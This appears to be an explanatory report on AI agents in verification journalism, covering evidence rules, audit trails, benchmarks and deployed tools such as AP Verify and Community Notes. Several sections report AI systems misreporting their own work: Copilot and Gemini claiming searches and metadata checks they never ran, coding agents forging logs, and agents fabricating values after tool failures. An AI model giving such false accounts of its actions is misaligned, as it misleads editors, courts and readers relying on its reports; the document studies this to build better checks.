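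In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), a US appeals court considered whether a social media page could be used as evidence. Prosecutors had relied on a printout of a profile on VK, a Russian social network, to link a man to an email address used to send a forged birth certificate. The page had his name, photograph and work details, and a federal agent testified to having seen it online. The court threw out the conviction because nothing showed that the man had created or controlled the page. A hash and a perfect capture would not have made the printout admissible, because the page's existence was not in dispute.

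People also falsely claim that real footage is fake. In *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfake technology exists but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Lee (2026) reports in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the council's new guidance for judges cites the decision. The guidance is not binding and relies on existing tools, such as chain of custody and cross-examination.

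### Rules on AI-assisted evidence

Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a digital copy matches the original, normally by comparing hash values. An agent could run the comparison, but a person has to sign the certificate.

An AI system's conclusions are harder to admit as evidence. A US committee has drafted a Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert witness and that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. An agent's finding that a video shows a particular street would probably fall under this rule. Under the version in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the party would have to show that the output is reliable, ordinarily by calling an expert to explain the system. The judge would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether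 anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

An investigator can use an agent to find candidate streets, then compare the buildings personally and testify about that comparison. This puts the investigator in a much stronger position because the other side can question a person about the match.

The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected deepfakes. At present, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find an item authentic, and testimony from a witness who recognises it usually suffices. Under the draft, someone who calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness's word would not ordinarily be enough for this, because witnesses can sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing.

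*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a September memo by the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, that lists eight facts that could support a challenge. They include missing metadata, unexplained compression artefacts, the absence of the original file and gaps in the chain of custody. The first three are normal in anything downloaded from social media, so this draft could make authentic open-source footage easier to challenge. A thorough collection record would help by showing that the file was already in that state when it was collected, but only the person who filmed the event can supply the original.

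Neither draft is close to becoming law. The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance Rule 707 for now, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest date it could take effect more than three years away. The committee is holding Rule 901(c) in reserve because courts have seen few cases. In an early 2026 survey, 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded (1.6%) reported a deepfake challenge. That figure cannot include fakes nobody noticed. Brinsa recounts a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment, and the deception came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing. It is unknown whether AI produced the recordings.

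Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has submitted draft rules on AI-generated evidence to the province's attorney general, Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*. Under the draft, a court could require a party to identify the AI system, training data and prompts behind its evidence. If a court found that material was undisclosed AI output, it would presume the material inadmissible.

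Prompts were contentious because they can reveal a lawyer's strategy. The draft lets the judge decide whether they must be disclosed, but a party that withholds them may be unable to use the evidence. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, points out that asking an AI about someone's *lack* of productivity gets a different answer from asking about their productivity. Fact-checkers have the same problem, as WITNESS found when a leading question made Gemini place a Kyiv photograph in Los Angeles. An investigator should therefore save the exact prompt with the answer.

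### What an agent should do, and what it can damage

People under pressure forget repetitive tasks such as capturing pages, hashing files, requesting timestamps and writing log entries. An agent can do these every time, provided it calls dedicated software for each. If a language model reproduces a page itself, it writes a new document, and if it states a digest without running a hash program, it has made the digest up. This is a realistic worry, because Copilot has reported reverse image searches it never ran.

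An agent is also a good auditor of an archive. It can look for:

- files whose digests no longer match
- captures without source code or a time
- transfers with no named recipient
- links in a draft article that nobody has saved.

If a post is still online, the agent can capture it again and log the new capture under its own date. It must never fill a gap in the old log with a plausible guess, because one invented entry would give a court reason to doubt all the others.

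An agent can damage evidence just by opening a photograph and saving it again. The new file may look identical, but it has a different digest and may have lost its EXIF data. Telling the agent to be careful is weak protection, since models sometimes work around instructions. The archive should give the agent read-only access to evidentiary copies and a separate folder for its own files. The archive software should write the custody log so that the agent cannot revise it.

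If an agent stores only a summary saying that a video "shows soldiers beside a school" and discards the video, nobody can later check whether they were soldiers. Summaries also leave out doubts, as GPT-4o's did in the test of weak and circular sources. The agent should save the page first, then attach its summary as a separate item with the model's name and version. It should also record its searches and tool calls in the audit trail.

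### Keeping uploaded material confidential

Confidential material may leave the newsroom when an AI agent examines a video on another company's servers, or when someone runs a reverse image search on an unpublished picture. The Berkeley Protocol predates these agents, but its warnings about outside software apply to them. It warns that companies may give in to government pressure for private data, and that free tools may make money by selling information about their users.

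A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September. It did not affect business customers whose agreements with OpenAI already ruled out storing their data, which is a good reason to prefer such terms for sensitive work.

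A newsroom can do much of the work on its own computers. Any laptop can compute hashes, and a model with downloadable weights can transcribe or sort files locally. If a stronger outside model is necessary, the newsroom may need to send it only a working copy with the faces blurred, or a crop showing the skyline.

A website's owner can see the IP addresses of its visitors, so an agent that opens thirty public pages of a militia's site from a newsroom's network may reveal the investigation. The usual precautions are a VPN, which hides the visitor's address, and a browser that nobody uses for personal accounts.

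The agent can handle public posts without asking if it follows those precautions, but an editor who knows the risk to a source should approve any upload of that source's private files.

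## Checking the agent's account of its own work

Open-source investigators usually publish the steps behind a finding so that readers can check it, for example by comparing the same rooftops in the same satellite image. A fact-checking agent can also describe its steps, but the description may be false even when the verdict is right. To repeat the agent's check, a reader needs a record of those steps that the model didn't write, along with saved copies of the evidence.

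### An invented provenance report

In the Tow Center's test of August 2025, in which all the chatbots did poorly, one of the ten pictures was a news photograph from the earthquake in Myanmar. The researchers uploaded it to Microsoft's Copilot as a screenshot. As CJR recounts, Copilot replied that it had:

- extracted the photograph's EXIF metadata
- run reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex
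- analysed the shadows with Bellingcat's Shadow Finder, which works out where on Earth a shadow could have a given length
- looked up the photo credit in the records of the US Copyright Office.

The agent concluded that John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. It had done none of the work it described, and the screenshot had no EXIF data to extract.

Most editors would have caught this error because the conclusion was absurd. If the conclusion had been a plausible town in Myanmar, the same list of methods would have looked like careful work, because it is close to what a good investigator would do. A convincing description of a method is therefore no evidence that anyone used it.

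### The narrative and the log

A model's narrative is its account of what it did. The model writes this account the same way it writes the rest of its answer, and nothing forces either to match the steps it actually took. The log is the surrounding software's record of each time it runs a tool. Copilot's narrative described at least three reverse image searches, but an accurate log would have shown none.

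Comparing an agent's account with the record of its tool calls is easy to automate. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, made this comparison for 13 models working with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In between 0% and 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported tool results when the software had not run any tool calls.

The main cause was a flaw in the software. The model was supposed to write a tool request and wait for the result, but sometimes it wrote a final answer along with the request, and the software accepted the answer without running the request. Developers can prevent this by making the model stop after each request. Most of the models were small or from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the flaw could affect any model.

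Models can also forge the log itself if they have the chance. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of incidents with coding agents, lists 86 cases in which an agent claimed an action or investigation without evidence of having done it. Another 53 involve forged evidence, such as fake terminal logs. In one, an agent caused a crash and then made up a history of changes to the code. These counts don't show how common such incidents are. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling of the agent's own work in 1.8% of public coding sessions.

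The software should therefore write this log, just as it should write the custody log for evidence.

### When a tool runs but returns nothing useful

A log entry shows that a search took place, but the search may have returned only half a page or nothing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool call fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value the tool had not supplied or blamed an invented restriction.

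Under the standard instructions, the model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error, but it was dishonest in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success and had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". The rate across all types of failure was 14.1%. Requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering cut this to 0.87%. An agent's report should state the same for every source.

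Incomplete data causes similar trouble. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, put faults into the tools of four agents. Across 2,100 runs, between 6% and 26% ended in a confident wrong answer, depending on the model. The rate was 38% when a tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15% when it denied permission. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

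Kaynar and colleagues first had a stronger model veto answers that looked fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. They replaced the vetoing model with ordinary code that checks whether the answer's main values appear in the tool outputs and recalculates totals. Together with a model that supervised the steps, the code raised correct results from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%.

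Fact-checking software can use the same method to confirm that every date, figure and quotation in a verdict appears in a saved page. This check doesn't show whether the page is complete. If the page contains only half the sales table, adding up the rows again gives the same incomplete total of $32,000.

### Correct locations with unreliable explanations

Logs are less helpful when a model identifies a place only by looking at a photograph, because it calls no tool. GeoRC, a Georgia Tech benchmark, tests whether models can explain such guesses. Talreja and colleagues had three top GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion Radu Casapu, explain how they located 500 Street View scenes. All three explained the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves, for a total of 800 explanations.

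One expert concluded that a road in a picture was in Argentina. The double yellow centre line suggested the Americas. One electricity pole was wooden, in a style common in North America and also found in Argentina. Another was round and concrete, like those in parts of Europe and Argentina. A ridge to the east and the dry vegetation fitted the Sierras de Córdoba. The expert was certain of the country and suggested one road in San Luis province as a good fit. A reader who knows nothing about electricity poles can still check the picture for each of these features.

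Georgia Tech (2026) summarises accuracy as 90% for the best model and 96% for the team of experts. In the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 91.2% of the time and the three experts did so 90.0%, 96.7% and 97.3% of the time, so the model narrowly beat one expert.

To score an explanation, a small language model compares each point in it with all the points in an expert's explanation and rates the overlap from 0 to 100. The average of these ratings is the precision. Recall is the average when each of the expert's points is compared with all the points in the explanation being scored. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

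| Author of the explanation | Right country | Explanation score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with each other | 90.0–97.3% | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4% | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| A model that knew the location but never saw the picture | – | 18.1 |

The score measures agreement with an expert's choice of clues, not whether the explanation is truthful. The experts scored only 56.7 against each other, because one may notice the poles and another the soil. A truthful explanation based on unusual clues would score badly. The bottom two rows are still worrying, since Llama's explanations matched the experts' only slightly better than explanations written without the picture.

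The individual errors are more informative than the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one scene in Ukraine but added that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, although it had no access to Google Maps or any other tool. Copilot failed in the same way, but Gemini got the country right, so someone who checked only the country would have missed the false claim about the search.

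James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that the models recognise a place for many reasons at once and then go "hunting for evidence to support that". If he is right, asking a model for a longer explanation won't reveal how it got its answer. The clues it lists are still useful, because a person can check whether they appear in the picture and whether they point to the country in the model's answer.

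### What the audit trail should contain

An audit trail should let a reader start from any sentence in the verdict and find the evidence for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this field, recommends recording which tool an agent chose, what it sent to the tool, what came back and which later steps used the result. For a fact-check, that means roughly these fields:

| Field | What to store | Who writes it |
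|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and available tools | Software |
| Prompt | The full instructions and claim, with the image file as the model received it | Software |
| Queries | The exact wording of each search or tool call, the service used and the time | Software |
| Raw results | Everything the tool returned, including errors and empty lists | Software |
| Archived copies | Each page or image the agent relied on or rejected, with its hash | Archiving software |
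| Supporting passages | For each sentence of the verdict, the exact words behind it and the copy that contains them | Model, with a code check that the words are there |
| Rejected evidence | What the agent read and set aside, and why | Model |

People tend to leave out the last field because it doesn't support the verdict. But a reader who disagrees with the verdict will often have seen evidence against it, and will want to know whether the agent missed that evidence or had a reason to dismiss it.

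Take an invented claim: "The city closed Mill Bridge on 2 December because inspectors found cracks." An agent checks it on 4 December, and its trail looks like this:

| Time (UTC) | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:01 | Model version and settings stored. Prompt: "Check this claim. Cite a passage for each sentence." |
| 10:02 | Search for "Mill Bridge closed December": nine results. Copy A saved, a city notice from 25 November: "Mill Bridge will close to vehicles on 2 December for drainage works." |
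| 10:03 | Search for "Mill Bridge cracks": four results. Copy B saved, a resident's post with a photograph of a cracked pillar |
| 10:05 | Reverse image search for the photograph: one match. Copy C saved, a 2019 article that shows the same pillar on a different bridge |
| 10:06 | Request for the city's latest inspection report: server error |
| 10:07 | Copy B rejected as evidence of cracks, because copy C shows that the pillar belongs to another bridge |

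The agent then writes: "The city closed the bridge on 2 December (copy A). It gave drainage works as the reason (copy A). We found no reliable evidence of cracks, but could not open the latest inspection report (request at 10:06)."

The trail supports most of this, but it also shows a mistake. Copy A is from November and announces a closure, so it can't show that the closure went ahead. The agent needs a report from 2 December or later, or it should write that the city planned to close the bridge. A reader would probably never have noticed the mistake without the exact passage.

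Few people will read a raw log of several hundred entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that turns the log of a coding or data-analysis session into a diagram. A reviewer can click on a conclusion and follow links back to the files, commands and tests behind it. Ordinary software records the log, but a language model groups the entries and draws the links. The diagram is therefore an interpretation, and Kim and colleagues advise trusting the log more.

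The system's demonstration covers two sessions and doesn't measure how often the links are right. *AgentTrails* (2026), a similar project, notes that no benchmark with known correct answers exists for measuring this. A reviewer can use an agent's diagram to find the relevant page, but should still open that page.

### Repeating a check later

Running the same agent again may give a different answer even if nobody made a mistake. The company may have replaced the model, and many models generate text partly at random. Search engines update their indexes, and people edit and delete pages. Small changes to the input can also change the answer. In the Tow Center test, chatbots sometimes called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse. WITNESS found that rewording a question could have the same effect.

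Exact repetition works when the tools never change. Gurram resent 10,396 stored requests to the simulated tools and got the same results every time, except for the run dates in weather forecasts. Unlike any live search engine, the simulator always returns the same output for the same input.

With a good audit trail, a reader can still recheck a lot:

- whether each saved copy still matches its hash
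- whether the quoted words appear in the copy, and whether they support the sentence
- whether any calculations are correct
- whether another person or model reaches the same verdict from the saved evidence alone.

The last test checks the agent's judgement separately from its search, as *RW-Post* did by giving models the Snopes evidence. If a second reader disagrees with the agent about the same evidence, differences in search results can't be the reason.

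Saved evidence can't show what the agent failed to find. Finding that out takes a new search, which is a new check with its own date. Suppose somebody repeats the Mill Bridge check in January and the inspection report opens. If it describes cracks, the verdict should change, but the old one was still a fair account of what was available on 4 December. The newsroom should keep both verdicts and explain what changed.

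### Checking citations

Agents can audit citations in their own drafts, in another agent's or in a reporter's. There are four things to check, and they become steadily harder:

1. The cited page exists, and the log shows that the agent opened it.
2. The quoted passage is in the saved copy. Code can check this exactly.
3. The passage supports the whole sentence. This takes judgement, as with "closed" and "will close".
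4. The source is right. This takes other sources.

An agent can use evidence accurately and still justify its verdict less well. Three people graded 40 explanations by *RW-Post*'s AgentFact on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanations scored 0.95 for using evidence accurately but only 0.76 for justifying the verdict. Explanations from Snopes articles scored 1.00 and 0.94 on the same two measures.

Citation checks also miss sentences that have no citation, and they can approve a sentence whose source is outdated or selective. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to using citation checks on the long research reports that AI agents now write. They built a checker that reads the whole report for context, runs its own searches and queries each document it finds in detail. With GPT-4.1, it agreed with their benchmark's labels on 83.4% of claims. Four older checkers,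 which mostly match claims to short search excerpts, agreed on 52.5% to 58.5% with the same model.

The comparison somewhat favours the new checker, because earlier versions of the benchmark's labels had gone through revisions that it proposed.

### Audit-then-score

Those revisions were part of a method for correcting benchmarks. A benchmark normally treats its human labels as the truth, so a model that is right where the human was wrong loses a point. To measure how often the humans were wrong, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check claims from AI-written reports on questions in their own specialities. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and 120 of these contained planted errors. Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

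The proposed remedy, audit-then-score, works like this:

1. An agent checks every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits a different verdict with its evidence.
3. An auditor compares this with the existing reasons and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger.
4. The benchmark gets a new version number, and only then does the agent receive its score.

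The specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger agent each time. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. They knew that both they and the agents made mistakes, but they didn't know how good each agent was.

They saw the same claims in every round, so some of the improvement could come simply from taking a second look. The first round suggests that this wasn't the main reason:

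| Specialist before the audit | Agent | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |

On the 16 claims that both the specialist and the agent got wrong, a second look never corrected the specialist's mistake. Those claims may have been the hardest, and the agent's agreement may have reassured the specialists, so this is not a reliable test of a second look on its own. In the third row, a wrong agent led specialists to abandon a correct answer in 4 of 23 cases. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than the gain of 32.

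Auditing also took less time than starting from scratch. The three audit rounds took about a third of the specialists' total time, because the specialists reviewed only disputed claims. A newsroom could use the same procedure on its archive, with an agent challenging old verdicts and a fact-checker deciding which challenges to accept. The newsroom would need to keep the old versions so that readers could see what changed and why. The procedure would miss every mistake the agent shares, since nobody reviews a verdict the agent agrees with.

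The result may not carry over to news. These were research claims that could take hours to check, and most of the hidden ones contained deliberate errors. Fact-checkers checking simpler claims would probably start well above 60.8% and have less to gain.

### When a second model is an independent check

One model's agreement with another does not reliably confirm that an answer is correct. In some runs of Gurram's study, the software secretly changed one detail of the agent's first request, for example by asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. A program that compared each final answer with the correct tool result found that the share of wrong answers rose by 22 points, from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three language models, judging the same answers by majority vote, found a rise of only 2.5 points.

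The panel had little chance of noticing, because its reference for a task was a description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without the correct temperature. A fourth model with the same reference would hardly have helped. Three human judges did no better with that material. They agreed with each other on nearly every answer, but their majority differed from the program in 18 cases. The correct tool results supported the program in 16 of these and the humans in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had instead described a plausible result.

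A second check is worth most when it uses information the first one lacked. In *DeepFact*, agents audited each other, and every pairing did better than the audited agent had done alone. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the auditing. Two of the three agents ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, but searched in different ways. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does.

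For a fact-check, the second model should receive the claim without the first model's verdict and run its own searches before it sees the first model's evidence. Using another company's model may also help, but less if both models read the same article. Code is a better check than either model for questions it can settle, such as whether a quotation appears on a page.

The reviewer's false alarms can also add errors. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 verdicts wrong, and a reviewer catches eight of those but also rejects nine of the 90 correct verdicts. More than half of its 17 rejections are then mistakes, and if the agent reverses every rejected verdict, it ends up with 11 wrong verdicts instead of 10. A rejection should make the agent recheck the verdict and show its evidence, rather than reverse the verdict automatically.

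A newsroom can measure how often the reviewer catches faulty checks, and how often it rejects sound ones, by adapting the hidden-claims method in *DeepFact*. The newsroom takes finished checks that it trusts, changes a date in some, swaps a citation in others, and mixes them with untouched ones for the reviewer to judge. The two rates show how far the newsroom can trust the reviewer's approval. It could test its editors the same way.

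## What deployed verification tools have shown

Newsrooms and platforms use AI tools every day on questions whose answers are not known in advance, as they are in benchmarks. Daily use shows whether people find a tool worth using, but seldom how often it is right, because hardly anyone records the correct answers afterward.

The harm from a tool's mistake depends on who decides what the public sees. In a newsroom, a journalist can discard a tool's wrong suggestion. On the social network X, volunteers rate AI-written notes before other users see them. A public chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked.

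### AP Verify

The Associated Press (AP) built AP Verify, a browser dashboard that puts its tools for checking photos, videos and text in one place. NewscastStudio's *AP launches AP Verify to support digital content authentication in newsrooms* (2025) lists reverse image search, frame-by-frame video analysis and social media tracking. The AI features include geolocation, landmark recognition, transcription, a chatbot assistant and a detector for AI-written text.

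Many of the tools in AP's verification dashboard come from other companies. Brooker's *AP launches verification dashboard for publishers to meet ‘demand for authenticity’* lists Graylark for geolocation, Trint for transcription, GPTZero for detecting AI text and Pipl for identifying people. The dashboard also alerts journalists when a colleague is already checking the same item.

AP's journalists had used the dashboard for about a year before AP offered it to other newsrooms in December 2025. NENPA, the New England newspaper association, says AP uses it daily across its global news operations. AP's published examples include authenticating footage of a flood in Texas, verifying a meteor sighting in South Carolina and debunking a mislabelled video from a football match. For the Texas footage, the journalists used reverse image search and a people finder to find the person who filmed it, then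 contacted that person themselves and got permission to use it.

AP chose these examples, so they don't show how often the dashboard suggests the wrong town or person, and AP has not published an evaluation that measures this. AP's verification specialists reviewed every tool in the dashboard, but Aimee Rinehart, who manages AP's AI products, told Brooker that "none of the tools are 100%" and that nobody should publish on a tool's result alone.

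Rinehart also mentioned a local broadcaster that admitted it sometimes ran the wrong tornado video and apologised the next day. In a newsroom like that, even an unreliable tool could prevent mistakes if it prompted someone to run a reverse image search first. AP could measure this by comparing how many corrections a newsroom publishes before and after it starts using the dashboard.

### The vera.ai tools

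vera.ai was a research project, partly funded by the European Union, that ended in 2025 after three years. DW Innovation's *Completing vera.ai* counts 23 tools and services that its 14 partners built or improved. Many are in the Verification Plugin, a free browser extension that more than 160,000 people a week used in early 2026. Others are in Truly Media, a platform on which teams collect and check material together. EBU's *And that's a wrap! Conclusion of the veraAI project* (2025) lists detectors for AI-generated images and speech, a geolocation tool and a searchable database of known fakes.

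Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, describe the part of the plugin that comes closest to an agent. The user gives this Assistant a web address. It collects the page's text, pictures and links, then sends them to several services at once:

- One looks for earlier fact-checks of the same text or pictures.
- One looks up the website, or the social media account, in lists of unreliable sources and known fact-checkers.
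- Others label the text, for example as opinionated or probably written by AI.

For each picture, the Assistant recommends further tools, such as a metadata reader or a check for content credentials. It gives no overall verdict, so the journalist has to weigh the results.

The Assistant received 18,106 requests in 2025, or about 50 a day, so most people who use the plugin probably use its other tools. About 31% of requests failed because the software could not read the page. Some users may have entered a wrong address, but news sites and social networks also change their layout and restrict access, which is also an obstacle for agents that read web pages.

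Milner and colleagues report the text classifiers' F1 scores from earlier tests, on which a perfect classifier would score 1.

| What the classifier identifies | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Opinionated sentences | 0.74 in German, 0.78 in English, 0.87 in Turkish |
| AI-generated text | 0.85 |
| Which of nine themes an article uses to frame its subject | 0.60 |
| Whether an article is reporting, opinion or satire | 0.49 |
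| 23 persuasion techniques | 0.24 |

The score for persuasion techniques is low partly because it gives every technique equal weight, including rare ones that the classifier seldom finds. Giving every individual label equal weight instead produces a score of 0.42. Even at that score, journalists should treat a highlighted sentence as a suggestion to read it closely. None of these labels shows whether an article is true, since an accurate article can use any persuasion technique.

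The team also asked 72 people at a conference of fact-checkers to rate the Assistant. They gave it an average of 3.56 out of 5, and 61% of them used it often or very often. In other sessions, fact-checkers and journalists verified an item with the tool and discussed how its results affected their judgement. These sessions tested usefulness rather than accuracy. According to CORDIS's *Boosting societal resilience with trustworthy AI tools*, the project tested its prototypes on real cases from media partners, but the summary gives no results. The most useful figure would be how often people reach the right answer with and without the tools.

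Fact-checkers' experience gives some reason for caution about these tools. *From Trust to Truth* (2025), a study of fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine, reports that image tools did much worse with screenshots than with original files. Deutsche Welle, a vera.ai partner, found in its own tests that detectors gave inconsistent results, especially for audio.

### Full Fact's claim-finding software

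Full Fact uses AI mainly to find claims worth checking. It describes software that collects text from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media and splits it into sentences, about a third of a million on a typical weekday. A language model labels each sentence by type and removes those that nobody can check, such as predictions. This leaves tens of thousands of claims, which users can filter by topic. The software also looks for claims that repeat something Full Fact has already checked, even if the wording is different.

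A newer version ranks claims by how much harm they could do, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). Full Fact developed this kind of system with Maldita, a Spanish fact-checker.

Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work* explains that a person still writes every fact-check and at least two senior colleagues review it. When the software makes a mistake, it therefore wastes some of a fact-checker's time or leaves a claim unchecked, but it doesn't publish a false verdict.

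Full Fact reports on its web page that over 40 organisations in 30 countries use the software. Its annual review for 2025 gives a total of 29 organisations in 14 countries. The larger figure may include organisations that used it in earlier years.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from a survey of Arabic-speaking fact-checkers in Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking*. Twelve of 15 organisations reported that they could now check speeches live and publish soon afterwards, which seven of them could not do at all before. This is self-reported, but people usually know whether they managed to do this.

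Full Fact gives no accuracy figures for the software. The important figure would be the number of serious claims it misses. Fact-checkers notice when the software suggests a boring sentence, but they never see a dangerous claim that it filtered out. To estimate the number missed, someone would have to read a few complete transcripts, mark every claim worth checking and compare those claims with the ones the software selected.

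### How a Community Note reaches the public

Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

Software applies this rule using everyone's past ratings. In simplified form, the published algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

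rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm calculates a person's viewpoint as a number from how they rated earlier notes. If a rater and a note lean the same way, the last term is positive and accounts for some of the approval. The decision then depends mainly on the note's general appeal, which is what remains after the algorithm removes the effects of leniency and viewpoint.

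Take two invented notes, each with 80 ratings from one side and 20 from the other:

| Note | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Note A would win a simple vote, but Community Notes would favour note B because almost all of note A's approval comes from one side. A large group therefore can't get a note accepted on its own.

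In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to become "helpful" and about five to become "not helpful". All other notes stay at "needs more ratings", and X does not show them to the general public.

### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, anyone has been able to connect an AI writer to Community Notes. Volunteers rate its notes like any others. The largest such writer, Community Writer, belongs to X. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a preprint by the engineers who run the programme, explain how it works:

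1. It receives posts that users have flagged. A user can request a note directly, and questions such as "@grok is this true?" also count as a sign that a post needs one.
2. A small model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and the system drops most of the others.
3. Two versions of Grok research the post and draft notes. Either can decline if the post needs no context or good sources are missing.
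4. Several filters reject weak drafts. One compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note calls a picture old or out of context, a cited page must contain exactly the same picture.
5. The system submits the remaining notes, and volunteers rate them.
6. Another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

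The screenshot filter does not accept a picture just because it is similar, which is the rule a checker would follow when tracing a photograph. The other filters mostly predict what raters will like.

The share of AI-written notes has grown quickly. In an early count published in CJR, the Tow Center identified eight AI accounts that wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. From 2 to 29 June 2026, Community Writer alone wrote 52% of the notes rated helpful. In September, its six accounts wrote 55% of the notes rated helpful and more than 90% of all AI-written notes, according to DiResta (2026), who wrote the analysis in *Briefing* with two journalists from the newsletter Indicator.

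In February 2026, X also introduced a closer form of cooperation called Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it as volunteers rate it and suggest changes (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). Miller and colleagues left these notes out of their figures.

### Five percentages for one system

In June, Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which volunteers rated about 3,600 helpful. Its success rate could be 1.5% (of drafts), 9% (of submissions) or 29%, depending on what one counts.

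| Figure for June 2026 | Calculation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Helpful notes ÷ drafts (3,637 ÷ 239,850) | How much drafting it takes to get one published note |
| 9.1% | Helpful notes ÷ submitted notes (3,637 ÷ 40,050) | How often a submitted note wins over the raters |
| 29% | Ratings that went to notes later found helpful ÷ all ratings of its notes | How often a volunteer's effort leads to a published note |
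| 52% | Its helpful notes ÷ everyone's helpful notes | Its share of what the public can see |
| 55% | Views of its helpful notes ÷ views of all helpful notes | Its share of what the public does see |

The first two rows are approximate, because the preprint counts posts and can count the same post again when the writer revises a note.

The system's own filters removed most of the drafts, and many of the submitted notes never got enough ratings, so the 1.5% doesn't mean that the other 98.5% of drafts were wrong. DiResta and the Indicator journalists found that 88% of notes from all writers, human and AI, were still waiting for more ratings.

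Comparisons between AI and human writers can be unfair when they count different sets of notes. Miller and colleagues report that human writers average a 10.4% helpful rate, slightly above Community Writer's 9.1%. But the human rate is higher because it excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. When the engineers applied a similar restriction to all writers, Community Writer had the highest rate. The Indicator analysis, which included deleted notes, found that X's AI writers did about as well as other leading AI writers and worse than some of the most prolific human writers.

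Deleting weak notes early also makes the record look better, because a deleted note can no longer become "not helpful". Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted and "not helpful" notes together as low quality.

Two studies from outside the company also favour AI writers. The R Street Institute's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X’s Community Notes Platform* announces an analysis of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, and its title states the conclusion. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on the live platform. According to Miller and colleagues, its notes were slower than human notes but of higher quality on average, once Li and Bakker adjusted for differences in how many ratings the notes received.

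### Helpful notes and accurate notes

Raters may reject a correct note or approve a wrong one. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives an example of the first problem. After the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers used screenshots of the Associated Press website, taken while it was updating its totals, to claim that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly published explanations. People and AI writers submitted notes, but none got enough support from raters on both sides to appear.

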